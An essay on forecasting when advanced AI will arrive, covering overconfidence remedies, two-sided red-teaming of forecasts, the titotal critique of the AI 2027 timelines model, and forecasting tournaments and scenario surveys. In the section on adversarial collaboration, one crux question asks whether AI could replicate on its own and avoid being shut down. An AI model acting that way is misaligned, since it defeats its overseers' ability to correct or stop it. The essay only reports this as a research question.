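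Expertise may not help much either. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at a Californian university to give ranges for figures about both the IT industry and the university. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, which suggests that their ranges were also narrower and so missed the truth about as often.

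### Giving every interval a probability

In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided the whole range of possible answers into intervals and asked participants to give each one a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. To get a 90% range, they started with the most probable interval and added its neighbours until the total reached 90%.

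In their first experiment, 103 people from Pittsburgh predicted the city's high temperature a month ahead in three ways. Ranges from the new method contained the true temperature 88% of the time, close to the intended 90%. Plain 90% ranges and separate low and high limits each contained it 74% of the time, which is evidence against relying on separate limits alone. However, everyone used all three methods, so their first answers could have affected the later ones.

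The new method also did better in the other two experiments. When 116 people predicted the temperature in Washington, 74% of the ranges from the new method contained the answer, compared with 29% of plain ranges. When 334 people estimated the years in which American presidents were first elected, the figures were 77% and 54%. People who switched from the new method to plain ranges made their plain ranges about 21 years wide, compared with about 16 years for people who started with plain ranges. Haran and colleagues took this as a sign that the method had changed how people thought.

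Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubt that it does. A person who sees eight or ten boxes on a form may feel that each should get some probability, even for outcomes they believe are impossible. The form itself would then widen the range. To avoid this, Hu and Simmons asked people for a best guess about a sports result or other people's preferences, had some of them fill in a distribution, and then measured everyone's confidence in the guess in the same way.

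Across ten preregistered studies, filling in the distribution usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect. In the second study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Their guesses were within five points of the result 38% of the time, but on average they estimated that chance at about 60%. Fans who filled in a distribution gave estimates about four percentage points higher than those who did not, so they were even more overconfident. Across the studies, however, the ranges from filled-in distributions were usually wider than plain 90% ranges, as Haran and colleagues had found.

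Two later studies help explain this. When people only ticked the intervals they considered possible, their confidence did not change noticeably. It rose when they assigned probabilities to the intervals, apparently because they put most of the probability near their first guess and found the result convincing. More than 60% of those who did both tasks gave some probability to an interval they hadn't ticked a moment earlier. Hu and Simmons also failed to reproduce the lasting effect on later ranges.

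The participants were members of the public, not experts, and a distribution of arrival dates is probably less concentrated than a guess about a football score. Still, the results suggest that a wider distribution after the exercise is weak evidence of greater humility. Forecasters need probabilities for each period anyway, so the method is worth using with two precautions. They can tick the periods they consider possible before assigning numbers, then explain any probability they give to a period they didn't tick. They should also keep the same periods before and after the revision, because splitting a period can raise the total probability assigned to it.

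### Averaging a forecast with its opposite

A forecaster can also argue against their first estimate, make a second one, and average the two. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested this on 101 students in Basel, who estimated the dates of 40 historical events. Half were then told to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether those reasons suggested it was too high or too low, and give a new answer. The other half simply estimated again.

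Averaging the two answers reduced the error by an average of 4.1% for students who argued against their first answer and 0.3% for those who just repeated the task. Averaging with another student's first answer reduced it by 7.1%. Of the 50 students who argued against their first answer, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate.

Averaging two estimates can improve on the first even when the second is worse. Suppose a forecaster says 2034 and AI arrives six years later, in 2040. The average will be closer than the first estimate if the second falls anywhere between 2034 and 2058, and 2058 is three times as far from 2040 as 2034 is. A second estimate of 2050 gives an average of 2042, which is two years out. But a second estimate of 2030 gives 2032, which is worse than 2034. The method helps most when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, which happened with 13.6%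 of the self-opposed answers and 7.9% of the repeated ones.

White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found no advantage from the special instructions. Students who estimated again without them gave the same date 20% of the time, so averaging changed nothing on those questions. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median improvement over the 40 questions, which was zero for 29 of these 51 students. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, and found that it fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

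In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig accepted that the advantage depends on the measure, but argued that people's reluctance to change their answers is a real effect that an analysis should count. Both sides agree that averaging two estimates from the same person improves accuracy. The case for making a second estimate is therefore reasonably well supported, but there is much weaker support for making that estimate oppose the first. Herzog and Hertwig also cite Vul and Pashler's finding that waiting longer between the two estimates increases the gain from averaging.

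Most of this evidence is about dates that historians already know, but the 2009 paper also mentions similar gains in forecasts of the 2007 Swiss parliamentary election, when people predicted once from their own point of view and once from that of someone unlike them. A forecaster with long timelines could likewise make a second forecast from the point of view of a colleague with short ones.

The simplest way to combine two arrival distributions is to average their probabilities for each year. If the invented forecaster with the 2034 median first gives 25% to arrival by the end of 2030 and then, arguing against themselves, gives 35%, the average is 30%. They should commit to averaging before making the second forecast, or they may pick the one they prefer. If forecasters choose which direction to argue, someone who tends to think only of delays could decide every time that the first forecast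 was too early, so a group may want to ask for one opposed forecast in each direction and average both with the first.

### When judgment and calculation disagree

Forecasters who use both approaches will often get two different answers. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example calculates a 60% chance of arrival within ten years but gets 45% after averaging their judgments. They can check which input would have to change to close the gap. With the doubling still at 20%, the ten-year probability is 64% minus a fifth of the probability of a halt, so a halt would need to be 95% likely to bring it down to 45%, which almost nobody believes. The disagreement must come from somewhere else, most likely the amount of work remaining, and the forecaster should re-examine the baseline before adding more shocks to either list.

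## Having critics attack the forecast from both sides

Forecasters who re-examine their own baseline may repeat the mistake that produced it. A red team is more likely to notice it, because its members did not choose the trend or write the code. But if every reviewer thinks the forecast is too early, they will look for errors that made it too early and miss the ones that made it too late. A fair review therefore needs people looking for each kind of error.

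### Running the review

1. The forecaster freezes the forecast by saving a dated copy of the arrival distribution, the definition and the model, and changes nothing until the review is over.
2. They publish the model and its inputs, and mark every number that came from judgment.
3. One team looks for reasons AI will arrive earlier than forecast, and another for reasons it will arrive later. Both get the same time, pay and access to the forecaster.
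4. For each objection, the team changes that one thing in the frozen model, reruns it, and records how many months the median moves and how much the probability of arrival by one early year changes.
5. The forecaster publishes a reply that accepts or rejects each objection with a reason, then reruns the model with all the accepted changes together.

The last rerun, which applies the corrections together, is necessary because their combined effect rarely equals the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model forecasts AI in eight years. One critic shows that only half as much work remains as the model assumes, and another shows that the work is going twice as fast. Each correction alone shortens the forecast by four years, but together they shorten it by six, not eight.

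Both teams can work through the same five parts of the forecast.

| Part | An argument for earlier arrival | An argument for later arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | It demands robotic skills that don't matter for the forecaster's purpose | A high benchmark score counts as arrival, even if the system can't do the job |
| Data | Companies have better models than the ones they have released | Test tasks are tidier than real work |
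| Functional form (the shape of the curve) | Automated research will make the trend steeper | Growth will level off when spending does |
| Parameters | The doubling time comes from a slow period | The doubling time comes from one unusually fast year |
| Missing shocks | A much cheaper training method | A treaty that limits training |

### The critique of the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project had released the model that April and offered to pay people who found faults in it. The model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

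The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's measurements of time horizons. An 80% time horizon of 15 minutes means that an AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 15 minutes. The project's forecasters gave 40–45% of the weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for infinitely many doublings is then

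4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

Titotal objected that the horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user had already changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although its median was 2035. On this curve, the horizon takes about 36 doublings and 44 months to grow from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes, then one more month to become infinite.

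The project's reply, written mainly by Eli Lifland, was that this test changes one input but wrongly keeps another fixed. If doublings get easier as AI improves, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon should start with a much longer doubling time, which moves the whole curve later. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but the date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends on only two numbers, and the original model included no uncertainty about one of them, the 10%. With 5%, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and with 15%, after 30, a difference of five years. The write-up barely justified the 10%, and Lifland added uncertainty about it in an update.

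Titotal and Lifland's team also disagreed about whether a superexponential curve makes sense. Titotal found an infinite horizon absurd because it seems to describe a task that would take a person forever. Lifland and his colleagues define the horizon relative to people, so an AI that can do coding tasks of every length as reliably and efficiently as required has an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible, the horizon's growth must outpace any exponential at some point. Lifland and his colleagues concluded that 45% was too little weight for this kind of curve.

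Their argument is good evidence that the curve steepens eventually, but much weaker evidence that it was already steepening at 15 minutes. Lifland guessed that the effect becomes substantial once tasks take weeks or months, and he accepted that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons.

### The error that moved the median nine months

Titotal's most productive test was to run the model backwards. The model multiplies the pace of research by a factor representing help from AI, which starts at about 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. When titotal ran it back to 2022, the factor fell below 1, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Titotal calculated that the model implied 66% faster progress in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the project's forecasters had estimated that AI tools were adding only 3–30%.

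The cause was a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code took the geometric mean of the two factors:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

Lifland had meant to do this only with the part of each factor above 1, which is the speed-up itself:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

Research at the halfway point was therefore going about 64% faster than he intended. Fixing this alone made the old model's median arrival date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. A red team arguing for either direction can run a model backwards like this without new data.

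Other objections did not imply a shift in the forecast of any particular number of months. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them almost equally well. One curve reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. The project agreed, but replied that forecasters do better with a rough model and intuition than with intuition alone.

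The model's second method began with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Titotal found that the code never used this curve, because the forecasters had entered their own dates for when AI would match the best human score. The forecasters replied that the curve had informed those dates, but they largely accepted that the step was pointless and dropped it from their next model. Titotal also wrongly accused them of leaving the dates out of the write-up, then apologised because they were in a table.

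The project awarded titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. It corrected everything the two had raised and made a few smaller improvements, which together moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's parameters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Freezing the forecast would have made the argument easier to follow, because Lifland put a revised model online after titotal had written most of the critique.

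### Why the other side needs critics too

Titotal's criticism aimed to show that the case for very early arrival was weak. Nobody wrote a matching critique that looked for reasons the model's forecast might be too late, though such errors do occur. In their reply, Lifland and his colleagues mentioned an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which correcting some key parameters moved the median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030.

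Suppose a model contains ten errors of three months each, five that make its date too early and five that make it too late. The errors cancel, so the date is right. A team that looks only for reasons to expect later arrival finds four of the errors that make the date too early, and the forecaster corrects all four. The date is now a year too late, even though every correction was valid.

Something like this may have happened to the *AI 2027* model. By November 2026 the same group thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone than a superhuman coder, would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the original median of August 2027 was closer to the truth than the corrected one. The bug still needed fixing, but the model may also have had errors in the other direction that no one was looking for.

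### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

A large prize can attract critics a forecaster would never think to ask. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities for AGI and offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved one of them past a threshold.

| Claim | Fund's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
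| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

An entry that moved the fund's 2043 figure below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. A panel of superforecasters would also review some entries and could recommend prizes the fund had failed to award, in case the fund's staff were reluctant to admit they were wrong.

The prizes were the same size in both directions, but the thresholds were not equally easy to reach. A judge who starts at 20% should not expect to move up or down on average. If the judge keeps reading until the probability drifts to either 10% or 45%, the chance of reaching 10% first must be 5/7, because

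5/7 × 10% + 2/7 × 45% = 20%.

An argument for late arrival was therefore two and a half times as likely to win. For the $1.5 million prize the ratio was about three to one, and there was no prize for raising the 2100 probability. This needn't mean that the fund favoured late arrival, because it chose thresholds that would significantly alter its thinking, and a higher probability for 2100 presumably would not have. A forecaster who wants equally strong attacks from both sides should choose thresholds equally far from the current forecast. For example, a forecast that starts at 20% is equally likely to reach 10% or 30% first.

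Critics argued both sides. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists an essay arguing that strong general AI is coming soon alongside Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's case against transformative AGI by 2043. But FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and the fund's team resigned. Nick Beckstead, who had announced the prizes, then wrote that they were very unlikely to be paid, so the contest never showed how much the entries would have changed the fund's views.

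Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. Entrants addressed either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The rules set no thresholds, so an essay could win by moving the judges' estimates in either direction. Judges gave two-thirds of the marks for considerations that changed their beliefs and one-third for clarifying concepts. Entrants had no shared forecast to attack, since the judges' probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

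Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries. By one entrant's count, only one of the six winners was mainly about timelines, and it pointed towards late arrival. In it, Halperin, Mazlish and Chow argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

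When a reader asked how much the contest had changed those views, Schukraft answered that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He said the judges had wanted the best challenges to their worldview, so he wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. Neither the announcement nor his reply gave probabilities from before and after the contest. No essay that argued mainly for early AGI won, but this is weak evidence of bias because only one winner was about timelines.

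The announcement also left unclear which arguments had persuaded the judges. Schukraft noted that the judges found some arguments in a winning essay much more compelling than others, and sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. Zvi, who had published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay but had not thought to enter it in the contest, pointed out in the discussion that readers could not tell which points had persuaded anyone. A public log of objections, replies and forecast changes, measured in months, would have preserved much of what the judges learned.

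### Eight weeks of argument between opposing groups

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed strongly about AI worked together to find out why they disagreed. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, thought an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was very unlikely. Eleven concerned participants, all experts in the field, thought it was a serious possibility.

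For eight weeks they read background material, debated online and by video call, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not why they changed their forecasts. The project also had no comparison group that just waited eight weeks, so even the concerned group's five-point fall may have had other causes.

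Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

The institute also asked participants for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and were likely to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate on its own and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants. The two groups also tended to differ on which questions mattered most, so resolving a question important to one group would often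 not change the other group's views.

These results are about risk, so they can't show whether argument changes forecasts of arrival dates. The groups barely disagreed on the one arrival question the institute reported. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But they could still have disagreed widely about dates, since two forecasters could both give 90% by 2100 while one has a median of 2035 and the other a median of 2075.

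The groups did disagree about when AI would go on to displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. If two forecasters agree on "AGI", a red team should therefore check that they also agree on what it would be able to do and how quickly the world would change afterwards.

Rosenberg and his colleagues reported the study in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025). Adversarial collaborations in other fields have also had mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported that nobody's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that they had learned when each side's theory holds. A timelines review could similarly end with two forecasters keeping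 their medians but agreeing on what evidence next year would favour each of them.

### Choosing people who believe what they argue

The simplest way to staff the two teams is to assign people at random, but a critic who is only playing a part may be less useful than a sincere one. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter did more to stimulate good ideas in the rest of the group than any of the three, possibly because people feel free to dismiss an objection when they know the speaker was told to make it.

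An assigned critic can still be better than none. In a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, Schwenk (1990) found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's unchallenged recommendation. Most of these experiments were about business decisions, and they didn't test probabilities or long-range forecasts. A group reviewing a timeline should look first for people who sincerely expect earlier or later arrival, and assign the role only if it can't find anyone. Someone with a median of 2029 will probably make a better case for early arrival than a colleague with a median of 2050 who was assigned to argue it.

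Sincere critics from one side can also do harm. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet military power. The panel's members already believed the agency was underestimating the threat, and they concluded that it was. They predicted about 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. No panel reviewed the same evidence from the opposite view, that the CIA's estimates were too high.

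Intelligence agencies now teach devil's advocacy and competing teams as structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to reduce bias. Few of these techniques have good evidence behind them. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested one called the analysis of competing hypotheses, which uses a table to compare each piece of evidence with every hypothesis. Analysts trained to use it were slightly less accurate than those who used no particular method. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61%. That is a reason to average the revised forecasts of several reviewers instead of adopting the one with the best-sounding arguments.

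*Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (Chang, Berdini and colleagues, 2018) argues that most of these techniques treat a bias as if it had only one direction, so analysts who correct for overconfidence cannot tell when they have become underconfident. A forecaster who has moved their median two years earlier because they had neglected accelerating shocks faces the same risk of overcorrecting. They can return the revised forecast to the team that argued for later arrival and ask whether the correction went too far.

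## How tournaments and forecasting groups have used these methods

Several large forecasting projects on AI have used parts of these procedures, usually for some purpose other than correcting one-sided adjustments. Some covered early and late arrival much more evenly than others, and few measured whether the procedures changed anyone's forecast.

### Four months of argument between forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts, forecast catastrophic risks and also answered two questions about when advanced AI would arrive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the timeline results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants refined their forecasts and arguments in teams. Each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments,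 and the institute gave prizes for good ones. Because the rationales summarised whatever members had raised, they covered arguments for both earlier and later arrival only as far as members disagreed.

One question asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to catch it out, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn an old Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. The other asked how likely it was that Nick Bostrom, co-author of the original reversal test, would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. The median answers were:

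| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median year | 2060 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 90% interval | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |

Only about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 24 experts answered these questions, so the medians are less reliable than the tournament's size suggests.

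### The teams' reasons for early and late arrival

Most of the arguments for early arrival were about the baseline pace. Teams pointed to the rapid improvement of language models, milestones that researchers had reached sooner than expected, and the hypothesis that larger models trained with more computing power would reach AGI without new theory. A few mentioned possible accelerating shocks, such as quantum computers or optical hardware that would make training much cheaper.

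The arguments for late arrival included more shocks. Teams mentioned wars, restrictive laws, deliberate efforts to slow AI down, global catastrophes, and attacks on AI systems by governments, protesters or criminals. They also gave reasons to expect slower progress even without shocks: scaling might stop working, most human behaviour leaves no data to train on, and spending on computing power could not keep growing so fast.

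Both sides had plenty of arguments, but the early side mostly argued that the trend would continue, while the late side often named events that would break it. A forecaster who accepted the trend as a baseline and then searched the rationales for shocks would find more that delay AI than accelerate it.

One team did reverse a shock. It suggested that wars might have halted progress, then added that "this reasoning could also be used for accelerating development", because of arms races. This is the first step of the reversal test, but to finish it the team would have had to give each kind of war a probability and a size.

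Another team warned that most of its own members might be drastically underestimating near-term progress. It reasoned that more data and computing power probably can't overcome some bottlenecks, but that not all of them have to be overcome for AGI to arrive this century. This is similar to the exercise of assuming your first estimate is wrong and asking why.

Teams also used forecasters' track records to argue for both conclusions. Some noted that for decades people had predicted AGI too early, while others noted that AI had recently beaten expectations. These observations are compatible because they cover different periods. One team thought the difference in periods explained most of its disagreement, since members with short timelines extrapolated from the past year or two and members with long timelines looked back over about 75 years of AI research.

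### Why the tournament can't show that argument moved forecasts

The medians in the table summarize the forecasts people held when the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, so on their own they don't show how much anyone's view changed during it. Comparing each person's first and last forecasts would show that, but the difference would also reflect four months of news. One team noted that the date for AGI on Metaculus had moved 15 years closer in recent months, as new models came out. To isolate the effect of the arguments, the institute would have needed similar forecasters who followed the same news without joining a team.

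A survey after the tournament defined AGI differently, as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something that transforms the world as much, and it offered no reward for accuracy. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert gave it 25%. Both are far below what the same groups had said about 2050, but because the definition and incentives had changed, the drop doesn't show that people had moved towards later dates.

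The tournament's scoring may have given people little reason to look for neglected shocks. To score forecasts for years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants earned points for predicting what other superforecasters and experts would forecast. Someone who discovered an important accelerating shock would earn no points for it unless others came to believe in it too. The prizes for rationales partly made up for that by rewarding people who persuaded others.

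Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring, but Hadshar explains in a companion post on AI risk that this was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than accuracy.

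The institute also put some of the superforecasters' answers into researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when the computing power needed to train transformative AI will become affordable. The model then gave about a 20% chance of this happening by 2050, compared with about 46% using Cotra's own inputs from 2020. The institute kept her estimate of how much computing power is needed, so the whole difference came from other inputs, such as the growth of spending, without assuming any wars or breakthroughs.

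### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

LEAP, the institute's expert panel, began in June 2025 with a question about three scenarios for the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reused the scenarios in a separate survey and printed them in full. Here are some of the differences:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | Makes rapid improvements to solar cells with human assistants | Turns years of research into months or days |
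| Freelance software jobs | Does half of those that take a person a day | Does almost all that take up to five days | Outperforms every human freelancer |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with help | Do it in any American home as fast as most people | Do it anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

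The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more.

The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 28% chance of slow progress and a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that panelists had only been choosing the *best match* among three descriptions, so "rapid" didn't mean that everything in that scenario would come true. Their more serious objection was that the question, like LEAP's later one about barriers to adoption, asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so 23% was a predicted share of the vote and not a probability.

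The share a panelist predicts will choose "rapid" can be well above or below her own probability of rapid progress. A panelist who sees a 10% chance of rapid progress predicts a share of 23% if she expects 86% of the panel to choose "rapid" when it happens and 16% when it doesn't. One who sees a 35% chance also predicts about 23% if she expects those figures to be 60% and 3%.

The institute accepted both points and revised its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the best match. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it doesn't correct the answers of people who misread the question. At least one superforecaster said he had given his own probability instead, and others probably did the same, because the scenario descriptions run to several pages.

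Asking about votes makes it possible to score the forecasts even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid. The institute will be able to count how many panelists say it has been and compare the forecasts with that count.

### How to word a scenario question

The survey by Karger and colleagues worded the question more clearly, asking participants for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's *most common* choice. Their answers are true probabilities, and the institute can still score them. The survey opened in October 2025, before the criticism of LEAP, so the new wording wasn't a response to that criticism.

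On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 39%, moderate 47% and rapid 14%. These probabilities can't be compared directly with LEAP's vote shares. Someone certain the panel would split 28–49–23 should give the moderate scenario 100%, because it would be sure to get the most votes. The participants had also read LEAP's early averages as part of the question, which may have influenced their answers.

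Even this version combines two beliefs, one about AI and one about how the panel will judge it. The simplest solution is to ask about them separately:

- How likely do you think it is that each scenario will be the best description of AI at the end of 2030?
- How likely is it that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice?

The first answer is the one to use in an arrival distribution, and the second can be scored.

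The range of options also matters. LEAP's slow scenario already includes large advances, such as robots that make coffee, so panelists who expected AI to stall had nothing lower to choose. A critic thought there was less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI would have the abilities in the slow scenario by the end of 2030, while some panelists thought it had them already, yet both would have had to answer "slow". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents four classes of scenario for 2030 from the OECD. The first is a true stall, in which AI can quickly do many tasks that take people hours but remains unreliable and needs a lot of human help.

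The rapid scenario has no upper limit either. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects AI to barely match the description in 2030 would both choose it. Adding "slower than slow" and "faster than rapid" options would separate people who expect more extreme outcomes from those who expect roughly what the scenarios describe. Adding only one would split just that end of the range and could inflate its probability.

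For a timeline, asking when a scenario will arrive is even better, because a panelist who expects rapid progress in 2031 and one who expects it in 2070 could give the same answers about 2030. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked panelists when the rapid scenario would arrive, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The same wave repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how opinion changed over most of a year, but not why, since the institute didn't run an exercise in between that could explain the change.

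### Forecasts that depend on an event

Karger and colleagues also asked about a "Manhattan Project for AI", a policy that would probably speed up AI. In it, the American government would spend about $120 billion a year on improving AI's abilities and make it easier to get permits for data centres and chip factories. Participants estimated how likely the government was to adopt this policy by the end of 2026, and how likely each of the three scenarios would be if it did.

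Those answers contain most of what a shock list needs. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 14% chance overall and a 24% chance with the programme, and thinks the programme is 5% likely. The chance of rapid progress without it must then be

(14% − 0.05 × 24%) / 0.95 ≈ 13.5%.

The possibility of the programme therefore adds only about half a percentage point to the forecast, even though the programme would make a big difference if it happened.

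The survey also included a shock that could cause delay, a tax of $50 per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI companies use. That is more than a third of the average American electricity price. Participants forecast the tax's effects on the economy but not on the three scenarios. Asking the same scenario question about the tax would have produced a matched pair.

The economic questions had a similar imbalance. For outcomes such as economic growth, participants gave a low, middle and high forecast for the rapid scenario but only a middle forecast for the other two. They therefore spent more effort imagining fast progress than slow. This probably did not affect the scenario probabilities much, because participants gave those earlier in the survey.

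The same project compared forecasts before and after correction. The researchers checked whether each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and whether their forecasts for the separate scenarios fitted their overall forecast. They contacted people whose answers failed and let them revise. Across each group, the corrections made little difference. The check covered only arithmetic and consistency, so a forecaster who had ignored every accelerating shock could have passed it. But it is a good model for testing the other procedures, because the researchers kept both versions of the forecast.

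In METR's pilot survey, only eight experts and ten superforecasters answered questions about acceleration after hypothetical test results. The median of the eight experts' answers is halfway between the fourth and fifth, so one person changing their mind can move it noticeably. The survey had no matching questions about how likely progress is to slow sharply after the same results.

### Written scenarios and the AI Futures Project

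Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, held an AI Pathways workshop with about 20 participants and four scenarios for 2030. The UK government has its own set of scenarios, AI Scenarios 2030. Such sets can help people notice futures they had ignored, but the share of scenarios with a given outcome shouldn't be used as its probability. Fast progress isn't 75% likely just because three of four scenarios involve it.

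A small workshop can't determine the scenarios' probabilities by voting. If 10 of 20 participants thought one scenario was the most likely, the share of all forecasters who agree could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, even if the participants were a random sample.

The AI Futures Project writes scenarios as continuous stories. *AI 2027* is the best known, and the group also has a slower scenario for 2032. In this format, the group has to explain how each event leads to the next, so readers can dispute a particular step instead of a date.

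A second scenario makes readers less likely to be swayed by the one future they have pictured, but most forecasters would consider both 2027 and 2032 early. Both dates come before the invented forecaster's 2034 median, and both are in the early tail for the experts in the institute's 2026 survey, whose median was 2050. A reader who wants a balanced pair can look for an equally detailed account of arrival after their own median, or write one.

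The group's forecasts assume that AI progresses about as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out treaties, strict limits on training runs and voluntary pauses by companies. They do allow for shocks that speed up progress, such as a better training method, because those are part of what is technically feasible.

Some delaying shocks are harder to classify. A blockade of Taiwan would change what was feasible by reducing the supply of chips, so it probably belongs in the forecast already. A recession might leave chips available but companies unable to pay for them, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as a change in feasibility. Readers who add their own events without first deciding which ones the condition excludes may count some twice.

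The adjustment itself is simple. Suppose a reader takes 50%, the middle of the group's range for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, thinks a deliberate slowdown is 20% likely, and gives a 10% chance of arrival before 2028 if one happens. The reader's unconditional probability is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

Quoting the original 50% as a forecast of what will actually happen would overstate it by eight points.

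### Documented use and general advice

A forecasting group's published probabilities rarely show which checks, such as a pre-mortem, its members used. In January 2023, for example, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong track records, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, while the tournament's superforecasters had just given 1% on their AGI question. Samotsvety was forecasting an AI that could pass a demanding Turing test, whereas the tournament's question depended on Bostrom affirming AGI. We can't tell from either number whether anyone first tried to explain both an early arrival and a late one.

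To document a reversal test or a paired exercise, a group would need to publish its first distribution, the exact prompts, the answers and the revised distribution. The critique of the *AI 2027* model came close because the group published its corrections and the new median, but the critics argued in only one direction. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk recorded forecasts before and after, but those forecasts mainly concerned catastrophe, not arrival dates.

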